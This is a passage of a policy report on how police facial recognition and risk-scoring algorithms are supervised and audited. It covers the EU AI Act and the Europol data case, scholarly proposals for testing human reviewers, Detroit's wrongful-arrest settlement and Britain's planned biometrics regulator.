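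Police have some reason for secrecy, since a detailed register entry could help a suspect avoid detection. But a system's name and general purpose rarely would, and New York's police have to publish a policy for each of their systems. Eticas had to infer how well VioGén works from a public list of women who had died, and the European register wouldn't have helped it much.

The supervisor gets more from the register than the public does. Police may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the register, so if forces obey the rule, the supervisor has the kind of complete list that New York's inspector general long lacked.

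### A supervisor the ministry can't instruct

The European Commission's *Article 74* requires each country to give supervision of these police systems to its data protection authority, or to another body that meets the same conditions of independence. A 2016 directive on data protection in policing sets those conditions. The authority must have its own staff and a separate public budget. Its members must serve for at least four years and may not take instructions from anyone. A government can remove them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the job. An interior ministry therefore can't assign the supervision to one of its own departments.

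The Court of Justice interpreted "complete independence", the phrase at the centre of these conditions, in *Commission v Germany* in 2010. German regional governments had the power to scrutinise the authorities that supervised private companies' use of personal data. Germany said this only ensured that the authorities obeyed the law. The Court held that the risk of political influence alone broke the rule, even if no minister had interfered. Officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please the people scrutinising them, which the Court called "prior compliance". It also noted that a government could have its own interest in private companies' data, for instance for tax or police work.

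The case wasn't about the police, whose work fell outside the 1995 directive that the Court was interpreting. But the 2016 police directive uses the same phrase, and the reasoning is if anything stronger when the authority is investigating the government's own officers. The judges allowed the authority some ties to politics. A parliament or government may appoint its leaders, and legislators may define its powers.

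The supervisor also gets good access to the software. Providers must give it the documentation and the training and test data, as far as it needs them for its work. In *Bridges*, by contrast, a vendor was able to keep the make-up of its training images secret. The supervisor can see the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. EU product-safety law also lets it acquire samples under a false identity. It can use these to test the software, but not to find out how officers treat a wrong match.

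An outside supervisor needs police records to do its work, but the AI Act lets forces withhold sensitive operational data. The Act doesn't change the separate powers that data protection authorities have under the police directive. A government that gave the job to another body would need to ensure it had equivalent access, or the supervisor could be independent but unable to see important files.

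The authorities can also demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. People can hold a police supervisor to account in court. Agence Europe's *Processing of personal data, EU Court of Justice clarifies rules* describes how Belgium's national security authority refused a man a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. The supervisor of police data told him only that it had carried out the necessary checks. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that such a decision by the supervisor is legally binding, so he can challenge it before a judge.

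### Automated matches and scores that others follow

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice came closest to setting a standard for police reviewers. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the rules on screening air passengers. Software compares passengers' booking data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review each match before the screening unit passes it on.

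The Court held that governments must give these reviewers clear, objective criteria, so that they work consistently and don't discriminate. The unit must keep records so that others can check its work. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's conclusion takes priority. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human intervention, partly because a passenger can't contest a match that nobody can explain.

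According to Commission figures cited in the judgment, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people the software had flagged were wrong matches. That is an override rate of at least 83%, whereas Spanish officers reportedly changed about 5% of VioGén's scores. Human reviewers can therefore reject a machine's output on a large scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many wrong matches they let through.

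This ruling applies directly to law enforcement, but only to the screening of passenger data. It doesn't require the same review for a face match or a risk score. But the judges based much of their reasoning on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a lawyer could cite the ruling to argue for similar safeguards elsewhere.

*SCHUFA* (2023) began with a refused loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt, and banks use its scores. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the rules because it didn't refuse the loan, and the bank couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

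If the same reasoning applied to policing, a force could not escape the rules on automated decisions just by having an officer accept a score. But the Court was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which excludes police work. The analogy is plausible because the 2016 police directive has a similar rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive still allows such decisions where the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

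Applying *SCHUFA* to VioGén would be harder than the low override rate suggests. A bank receives its score from another company, but a Spanish officer fills in the questionnaire used to calculate the VioGén score. His frequent agreement with the score therefore doesn't establish that he draws strongly on the software.

### Europol and the order to delete data

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data that national forces send it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises Europol, found that it was keeping large sets of personal data without checking whether the people in them belonged to categories that the law allowed, such as suspects and witnesses. The EDPS made the resulting decision on 3 January 2022, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023). ABC Color's *Tribunal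 de Justicia de la UE rechaza recurso contra la reforma* (2026) reports that the EDPS gave Europol six months to categorise newly received data and 12 months to categorise data it already held, and required it to delete any data still uncategorised after those deadlines.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed the law that June. The amendment let Europol, under certain conditions, keep processing data it had already received for ongoing criminal investigations.

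There was a serious case for this. Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing, European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol's new mandate* reports that member states considered the data crucial for fighting crime. If police seize a phone with 5,000 contacts, they may have to read many messages to find out which contacts are accomplices, and a fixed deadline could make them delete evidence in the middle of an investigation. Legislators also normally decide how much privacy to give up for security, and a regulator, whose job is to apply the law, has no right to keep them from changing it.

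The EDPS objected that the amendment retroactively legalised what the regulator had ordered Europol to stop. PYMNTS's *Europol faces new EU data probe* reports that the EDPS also complained that the new rules undermined its authority and covered people with no links to crime. The governments in the Council had an interest in the amendment because their own police forces had supplied the data and wanted Europol to keep analysing it. An agency that expects lawmakers to legalise what it was ordered to stop also has a reason to lobby for a new law instead of obeying the order.

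The legislators could have met the practical need more narrowly, for example by letting the EDPS extend the deadline for a particular investigation if Europol showed that it needed more time. This would have protected live cases while keeping the rest of the data subject to the order.

The EDPS asked the EU courts to annul the transitional rules and lost twice without a ruling on whether they were lawful. In 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that the rules did not directly affect the EDPS's legal position. According to eucrim's *General Court*, the court reasoned that the EDPS kept all its tasks and powers, and that an EDPS administrative decision could not restrict what legislators enacted. It also found that the rules left Europol some discretion, so they did not automatically produce a particular result.

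Riehle, in *AG*, reports that Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the Court of Justice, disagreed in May 2025 and concluded that the EDPS had the right to sue. The EDPS had relied on a 1990 judgment that let the European Parliament sue to defend its own powers. But the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 17 November 2026. Europa Press' *El supervisor europeo de protección de datos pierde recurso contra las reglas* explains that the EDPS is an independent authority but not an EU institution in the sense of the treaties. It therefore had to show that the law affected it directly, and it was unable to do so.

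The EDPS can still investigate Europol and issue orders, so Alexandersson (2026) goes too far in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a post on a Swedish campaign site, when he says the judgment makes the EDPS meaningless. But he rightly points out that the Court did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether Europol's continued processing respects fundamental rights. The EU institutions that can challenge a law without showing a direct interest include the two that passed the amendment. People whose data Europol holds have a stronger personal interest, but many probably don't know they are in its files.

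In law, the European Data Protection Supervisor is better protected than any American inspector general. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor, whereas President Trump removed federal inspectors general without following the notice rules. *Commission v Germany* protects an authority from pressure before it decides, but offers little protection if legislators change the law afterwards, because the judges accepted that legislators may define an authority's powers. The Parliament and the Council also appoint the Supervisor, so a Supervisor who wants a second term has a reason to care what they think.

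The EDPS will have more to supervise as Europol adopts AI. The 2022 amendment that let Europol keep the data also allowed it to train and test algorithms on personal data in research projects, after informing the EDPS. Under Article 74, the EDPS supervises AI systems in EU bodies, and the 2026 amending law kept this arrangement. The EDPS will also test biometric systems for Europol when outside testing is necessary. It has recommended planting errors to check whether human reviewers notice them, and it could do this at Europol.

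The Commission proposed a new Europol law on 24 June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU data watchdog warns of risks to privacy in Europol reform overhaul* reports that the EDPS supports a stronger Europol but is "particularly concerned" about the data of people with no established link to a criminal investigation. The draft would let Europol keep data on large numbers of these people for an "extensive and unspecified" period. The EDPS has asked for minimum safeguards and effective enforcement, but the Parliament and the Council will decide whether to include them.

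## Proposals for choosing, paying and empowering auditors

The EU's AI Act requires police forces to give reviewers training and authority, but no force has to show that its reviewers catch errors. Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, proposes that an agency should have to show that its human check works before it can use an algorithm. The agency would still produce the evidence itself, so someone else would have to check it. Other researchers have worked on how to choose and pay that person. In Detroit, a wrongful arrest led to rules that a federal court can enforce.

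### Why requiring a human check can backfire

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on people's role when governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. In 14, officials, vendors or judges stress that a person keeps the discretion to overrule the software. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green didn't draw a random sample, so the counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern controversial American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare.

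Green then argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion does little good if people use it badly, and he cites experiments in which they followed wrong recommendations and rejected right ones. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and were often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Meaningful review is also hard to achieve. In some studies, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

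His police example is London, where he writes that officers judged face matches correct at three times the true rate. That figure seems to come from comparing the 26 alerts officers accepted with the eight that proved right, which counts the four people officers lost in the crowd as wrong matches. But even if all four were on the watchlist, only 12 of the 26 alerts were right.

Green is also pessimistic about human oversight for a more general reason. Agencies buy algorithms because they predict better than people do, then ask the same people to check the predictions. This is a good argument when the reviewer has only the information the software had, but it is weaker when she has more. For example, an officer holding someone's passport can correct a wrong face match even if she is much worse than the software at comparing faces.

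The argument's last step is that requiring a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He also thinks these policies shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a wrong face match, the technology companies blamed the people using the system. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

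The evidence for this step is weaker. Officials defend algorithms by pointing to human review, but Green's examples don't show that they would have dropped the systems without that review. The British national database is a better example. Police chiefs gave up a match threshold that greatly reduced bias, and the Home Office later cited trained operators as a safeguard.

If Green is right, audits could have the same effect. He points out that even perfect reviewers would not remove the objections to a system that expands surveillance. If an audit found that operators catch 95% of errors, a force could cite it to defend cameras that many residents don't want. The audit wouldn't show whether the police should have the cameras, but it would still be worth doing, because the force will defend them anyway and the public should know how good the operators are.

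### Justify first, then vote

Under Green's alternative, the agency first writes a report, which must consider whether the use crosses a "red line". Many scholars and campaigners would ban facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate they become. If the use is permissible, the agency considers how much the decision depends on discretion in the individual case, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The required standard rises with the harm a mistake could do. Green combines the two considerations as follows.

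| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

The West Midlands model for predicting serious violence belongs in the bottom right corner of the table, because it was unreliable and deciding how to intervene in someone's life takes discretion. Live facial recognition is harder to place because it involves two decisions. Deciding whether two pictures show the same person takes little discretion, and fewer than 1% of British alerts were wrong in 2025, so according to the table, the software should mostly make that judgement. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions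 worse. But deciding whether to stop the person does take discretion, so a force would have to justify the two decisions separately.

If the agency wants to combine people and an algorithm, it must show that the combination works. Green recommends starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then repeating them with the officials who would use the system. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if people can oversee it and it improves their decisions. It also needs a plan for monitoring how they use it afterwards, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

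The agency then publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before anyone uses the algorithm. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires a public council vote much like Oakland's. State and federal agencies could use the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them. This procedure is weaker than a council vote because the agency still makes the final decision.

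### Checks that help and councils that give way

One objection is that some human checks improve results. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that people can work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. But according to Sterz and colleagues, remedies such as training and confidence scores seem to help inconsistently.

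Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping, but his demand for evidence about each human check is still reasonable. Producing that evidence would be hardest for small forces that can't run experiments. A national body could test a widely used product once, so each force would only have to test its own operators and working conditions.

The other objection is that elected politicians may simply do what the police want. Oakland's council approved the Flock cameras 7–1 after the city's privacy commission recommended rejecting them, though council members may have weighed the objections and still wanted the cameras.

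The Milwaukee police announced a moratorium on facial recognition the day after commissioners questioned them about it at a public oversight meeting. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) describes the meeting, a five-hour session of the city's Fire and Police Commission in February 2026. Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the police were still using the technology, and an inspector replied that they were, as needed. They had no internal procedures for it. Another commissioner, Bree Spencer, said she had not known and that her trust had diminished.

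This was hardly deference, but it depended on a commissioner asking the right question and on a room full of opponents. The moratorium was also voluntary, so the police may be able to lift it. Under Green's proposal, the department would have needed approval before its first search, so commissioners wouldn't have had to discover the practice by asking. They would still need expert help to judge the department's evidence.

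### Auditors who may be incompetent or self-interested

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is final, such as an officer reviewing a face match, from those who can only correct it later, such as an auditor. He assumes that both may lack competence or have bad incentives. He borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. From this he derives six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

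Laux uses "justification" to mean that overseers must show they can do the job. He suggests that an auditor of a hospital's AI system may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education, and the same is probably true of policing. Police auditors could prove their competence by finding faults that someone else has hidden in a set of invented case files.

Periodical mandates are term limits or rotation for auditors. Laux concedes that they can leave auditors with less experience. A police auditor could appoint its head for a single long term, so that the head has no hope of reappointment, and could move inspectors between forces while keeping its statisticians.

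Deciding as a group protects against one corrupt or prejudiced member. Laux thinks two people are almost always too few for pooled judgements to be much more accurate, so he would add a third reviewer to the AI Act's two if accuracy is the aim. But groups can also polarise or amplify their members' mistakes. Three police auditors should therefore record their findings separately before discussing them, and publish any dissent.

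In the fourth principle, "competence" means powers, not skill. No institution should have too much control, so the body that approves a police system should not be its only auditor. Laux also suggests that oversight providers could compete, as Airbus and Boeing did with different approaches to cockpit automation. The comparison fits the police poorly because an airline that buys the worse aircraft suffers much of the loss when something goes wrong, whereas a force that picks a lenient auditor gets a flattering report and the harm falls on the people it wrongly stops. Competition might help if someone other than the force assigned the auditors.

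Justiciability and accountability would let people challenge overseers. Someone in Shaun Thompson's position could ask the auditor to investigate his stop, and take the auditor to court if it refused. Laux also considers making overseers liable for negligence. Liability could make a police auditor too cautious if people could sue it for approving a bad system but not for rejecting a good one.

Transparency means publishing how the human check works and how well reviewers do in tests, in terms ordinary people can follow. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when told a human is in the loop, so telling them this is misleading if the human catches nothing.

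Laux derives these principles from political theory rather than from a comparison of good and bad auditors. He expects all six to improve incentives but is less sure that they improve competence. They are most useful as a list of ways an auditor could fail.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looked for lessons in how finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields organise audits. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the organisation's customer examines the product or hires someone to examine it. A third-party audit is done by someone who is supposed to be independent of both. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database counts as a second-party audit, because the Home Office was both the customer for the software and the laboratory's client.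 Eticas worked without a contract, and such work isn't conventionally called an audit.

But Raji and colleagues credit uninvited outsiders with some of the most important discoveries of algorithmic harm. The US government's standards institute had expertise and regular access to facial recognition software, but it tested the software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after an outside project called Gender Shades had examined the problem. A police auditor with excellent access could make the same mistake if only police officers and engineers choose its questions.

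Someone also has to decide which forces to audit. Public inspectors with few staff often choose based on complaints or signs of risk. Complaints are a poor guide to problems with facial recognition. If the software suggests the wrong person and an operator rejects the match, that person will probably never hear about it, and neither will many people whom investigators look into and then drop. An auditor should also choose some forces at random.

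Accreditation can show that auditors know statistics and follow a common method. It won't make them independent if each police force can choose from the accredited list, because the force can avoid anyone with a reputation for being strict. One body could accredit auditors and another could assign them to forces, so that neither the force nor the vendor chooses the auditor.

In every audit system Raji and colleagues surveyed, auditors had some way to see confidential information, but outsiders who examine AI products often struggle to get such access. A police auditor would need a legal right of access that no vendor contract can override. Raji and colleagues also list legal immunity and protection against retaliation among the privileges auditors may need.

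An agency may ignore an auditor's findings or use them as advertising. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, claimed to be 100% accurate by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The claim didn't address the legal objections to how the company had collected its pictures. A police auditor should publish its own results, including what it didn't test, and the agency should have to reply by a fixed date. For serious failures, the auditor needs the power to suspend the system, or at least to refer the case to a regulator that can.

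Who pays for an audit matters even if the auditor never lies, because the organisation that pays can choose a lenient auditor, limit the questions, allow too little time or keep the report secret. For example, the vendor HireVue hired a consultancy to audit its recruitment software, and Raji and colleagues say the conflicting accounts that followed show how a company can manipulate an audit by controlling its publication.

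A vendor and a police force want different results from an audit. The vendor wants the audit to show that its software works, but it may not mind evidence that officers use it badly. After the Williams arrest, the companies blamed the users straight away. A force might welcome evidence of faulty software, which would help it get a better contract, but not evidence that its officers approve everything. So if the force pays, the audit may be more reliable on the software than on the human check.

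The government could charge every force and vendor a fixed fee and put the money in a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the auditors. An auditor's income would then not depend on pleasing the organisation it examined. Fixing the fund's budget for several years would also protect it from cuts by a minister who disliked an audit. Public employees could do the audits instead, which may be better where police records are sensitive. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments risks shifting regulatory power to private actors. That risk is smaller for police biometrics, because a public authority carries out any outside assessment.

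### Testing operators with known cases

An auditor with access and secure funding still has to measure how well the operators monitor the system. Gaube and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2024 paper by Langer, Baum and Schlicker, treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the operator has to pick out evidence that something is wrong from everything else. In face matching, that evidence might be a different ear shape or an implausible age gap.

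The operator judges how different the two faces in each pair of pictures look. False matches usually look more different than true ones, but not always, because some strangers look alike and some people photograph badly. Her results depend on how well she can tell true matches from false ones and on how large a difference she requires before rejecting a match.

To separate the two, an auditor needs true matches as well as false ones. Suppose three operators each review 200 false matches and 200 true ones, and the auditor knows which are which.

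| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False matches rejected | 138 (69%) | 168 (84%) | 168 (84%) |
| True matches rejected | 62 (31%) | 100 (50%) | 32 (16%) |
| Ability to spot errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Readiness to reject | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two rows convert each percentage to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, or bell curve. 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 84% becomes 1, while 31% and 16% become −0.5 and −1. An operator's ability is the z-score for false matches minus the z-score for true ones, which is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 for A and 1 − 0 = 1 for B. Readiness to reject is the average of the two z-scores, which is 0 for A and 0.5 for B (textbooks usually reverse the sign of this average). The calculation assumes that impressions of true and false matches both follow bell curves with the same spread.

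B catches more errors than A, but only because she rejects more pairs, whether true or false matches. C catches as many errors as B and is twice as good at telling true matches from false ones. If the auditor had planted only false matches, B and C would have looked identical.

The difference matters most when errors are rare. B and C would each have caught about 11 of the 13 false alerts in the British figures for 2025, but B would also have rejected about 950 of the 1,898 true alerts, and C about 300. A would have caught nine false alerts and rejected nearly 600 true ones.

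Poor results on the two measures also need different remedies. An operator with low ability needs clearer pictures, better training or a different job, while one who is too reluctant to reject matches may need different instructions or targets. At the Met's Romford trials, the policy was to stop the person if operators disagreed, which lowers operators' readiness to reject a match, whatever their ability. An auditor could also calculate both measures for each ethnic group. If operators are worse at telling black women apart, asking them to be more sceptical will lead them to catch more errors but also to reject more true matches of black women.

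Half the matches in the example are false, and operators who noticed this would probably reject matches more readily than on an ordinary shift. To measure how readily they normally reject matches, an auditor would have to mix a few planted cases into their regular work over several months. This is easier with the national database than with live cameras, because the auditor can hide planted cases among the database's many searches.

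Gaube and colleagues distinguish monitoring from intervention. An operator may spot a wrong match and still fail to prevent the stop. Officers in Romford had already led the 14-year-old boy into a side street when the control room rejected the match. The auditor should therefore record both whether the operator rejected a match and when officers on the street learned of it.

A good result will eventually go out of date. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) attributes the skill needed to oversee AI to practice at work that AI now does. Operators of live cameras still compare pictures but now get little practice with wrong matches. Planted false matches would give them practice as well as a test, provided someone showed them their mistakes afterwards.

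Tests should also reproduce the pressures of the job. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on AI providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. An operator who does well in a quiet training room may do badly at the end of a shift, when a colleague is asking over the radio whether to stop someone.

### Detroit's court-enforced rules

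After a theft from a Shinola shop in Detroit in 2018, police used facial recognition to look for the thief, and the software suggested Robert Williams. An employee who had seen surveillance video but not the theft itself then picked him out of six photos, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Williams spent 30 hours in jail. His lawyers alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). The city settled in June 2024, agreeing to change how its police use face matches and to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

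The employee's identification seemed to confirm the match but added little evidence for it. The software had searched for someone who looked like the thief, so even a wrong result was likely to be a lookalike. If police put a lookalike among five people who resemble the thief less, a witness will probably pick the lookalike. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup".

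The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), breaks this link. Police may not hold a photo lineup until a supervisor confirms that they have independent, reliable evidence against the suspect. The lineup can't include the picture the software found. The officer who presents it must not know who the suspect is and must show the pictures one at a time. Police need further evidence to make an arrest even after a match and an identification, and two commanders must approve the arrest in writing.

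Two examiners and a supervisor also have to sign off on each match. They must record how many other pictures of the suggested person the database contains. If the database has eight pictures of him and the search returned only one, the other seven didn't look enough like the suspect, which is a reason to doubt the match.

The ban on lineups based only on a match probably matters more than the extra signatures. Detroit's 2019 policy already required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it, and it barred arrests based on a match alone. Police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. According to the ACLU, in every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit, police had put the matched person in a photo lineup.

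The agreement also required an audit of past cases. Within 180 days, the police department's own Civil Rights Division had to go through the log of face searches from February 2017 and find every arrest or warrant up to August 2023 that followed a match. For each one, it had to record whether police had held a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If they had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

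These are good questions for an auditor, but a first-party audit is a poor way to answer them, because the department that made the arrests also decides what counts as independent evidence. The agreement doesn't require the department to publish the results or to tell the people it arrested. In 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but couldn't immediately provide a summary of the findings. The department also said it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest. This is odd, because the audit should have identified those arrests up to August 2023.

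The police must send weekly and annual reports on their searches to the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department. The department ran 115 searches in 2020, about 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. About 60% of the 2020 searches produced a possible match, but only one of those in 2025 did. The department attributes the decline in searches to the new rules. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but they don't prove that officers followed the rules in the remaining searches. An outside auditor could read every file from the nine searches in 2025 in a few days.

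Detroit can also ask the Michigan State Police to run searches. The city's police say their reports include these searches. But when BridgeDetroit asked for the state's records of Detroit's requests since 2020, it got a $1,000 bill and narrowed its request.

Defence lawyers may become useful checkers, because they have a strong motive to find a wrong match. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers about facial recognition evidence. The agreement it describes only requires police to give their search forms to the prosecutor, and the ACLU says the information "may" then reach the defence. Either way, defence lawyers get the information only after police have charged someone.

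The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, a power that most auditors lack. But it has no inspector in the police department, so Williams's side would have to discover a breach and ask the judge to act, and the weekly reports they would rely on come from the police. Until June 2028, the police can't propose weakening the new protections. After that, they will need only the approval of the Board of Police Commissioners to weaken them.

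## Britain's planned regulator for police biometrics

The British government wants a regulator that would look for breaches and, in extreme cases, take a police force to court. Detroit's settlement created no such inspector. The government announced the plan on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The regulator would oversee how police and other public bodies in England and Wales use facial recognition and similar technologies. The Police Reform Bill, which is supposed to create it, was not yet before Parliament on 17 November, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026).

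### Who supervises the police now

Four public bodies share oversight of police biometrics. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has little power over how police use facial images. His legal functions don't include independent oversight of police images, as the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* notes. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, his office reviews how police keep and use DNA and fingerprints, and encourages forces to follow the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which covers live facial recognition. Ignoring the code is not in itself unlawful, though a court can take the breach into account.

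The ICO has much stronger powers, but only over personal data. The police inspectorate can examine almost anything a force does and recommend changes. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the equality duty that South Wales Police breached in *Bridges*. It can send a force a compliance notice and ask the High Court to enforce it. But the commission also deals with employers, landlords, schools and every other public authority, so it can't give police software much of its time.

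None of the four has the specific job of finding out how many wrong matches officers catch, and each could reasonably think it was one of the others' responsibility.

The last government proposed to deal with this overlap by abolishing Webster's office. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would also have scrapped the camera code and moved the casework on DNA and fingerprints to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance. Parliament hadn't passed the bill when the 2024 election was called, so it lapsed. There was a case for merging small offices with overlapping duties, but the bill didn't give anyone else the commissioner's job of promoting good practice with cameras.

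A legal review by Matthew Ryder QC for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had recommended more oversight through new legislation, codes of practice and an ethics board. It also recommended that police suspend live facial recognition until these existed (Say, *Ryder Review recommends new governance regime for biometrics*). The police carried on using it, so the new regulator will arrive after the technology has spread.

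### What the government has promised

The regulator would take over existing oversight roles and expand them, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. It would also advise ministers on new technologies. The government would write a statutory code of practice for the police, in consultation with the regulator, and a separate code for businesses. Any technology the police use would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, the regulator could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

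The law would also require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office says this means using facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in an area. That test would be easy to meet in a busy town centre, where someone wanted by the police could be present on most days. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests. If the rule allows a permanent camera because wanted people could always walk past, it won't restrict police use much.

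Another of the department's examples doesn't fit the rule well. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification requirements. The other 79 may all have been correct matches, and there may be good reasons to check that they are obeying their restrictions. But a registered offender who obeys his restrictions isn't a wanted person. The code will have to settle whether police can put him on a watchlist anyway, because an operator can't settle that by correctly comparing two pictures of him.

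The Home Office also credits the Croydon cameras with a larger effect on crime than its evidence supports. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Without figures for similar places that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of either fall the cameras caused.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the public has "spoken loud and clear" against facial recognition in the consultation, while the Home Office says the responses show strong support for its use and a demand for better safeguards. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* counts 13,845 submissions. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports 1,261 completed online responses and 588 separate emails, and says the department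 doesn't treat them as representative of public opinion. Whichever count is right, people chose whether to reply, so the consultation is better evidence of the arguments than of how many people hold each view.

### Bias tests don't cover the officers

Independent bias testing would address the failures in South Wales and in the national database, but much depends on what "independent" means. According to the November announcement, the new search software for the national database is without bias and the Home Office "has independently tested" it. The Home Office is also buying the software, so it can again decide when the public learns the results. The regulator could avoid this problem by commissioning the tests and publishing the results itself.

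The promise also covers only the technology and not the people who operate it. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, supports the plan partly because there will be "a real police officer making the final decision". The announcement includes no requirement for forces to prove that this officer notices the software's mistakes.

The code could close this gap by requiring every force to let the regulator plant false matches. It could also set a minimum share of these that operators must reject and a limit on how many true matches they may reject.

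### Six questions for the new body

The table puts the questions from the start of the report to the government's plan.

| Question | In the November announcement | Still to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and removes its head? | The body will be independent | The procedure and length of term |
| Who pays? | No budget | Its size and who can cut it |
| What may it see? | It will monitor compliance | Access to logs, rejected matches, settings and software |
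| Does it have the expertise? | It will advise on standards | Its staff and their skills |
| May it publish without permission? | It will provide scrutiny | Who controls its reports |
| What can it stop? | It can seek an injunction in extreme cases | Any lesser penalties, and what counts as extreme |

Who appoints the regulator's head matters more than usual because the Home Office has its own interest in the technology. It bought the biased search software, and it plans to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", according to Biometric Update. The regulator may have to investigate the department that sets it up. The Home Secretary already appoints the present commissioner and can order police inspections. The Independent's *Live facial recognition nationwide rollout amid major policing reforms* reports that she also wants the power to sack chief constables who perform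 badly. If she could also choose and dismiss the regulator's head, one politician would have power over the users of the technology and everyone who examines them, except the ICO and the equality commission.

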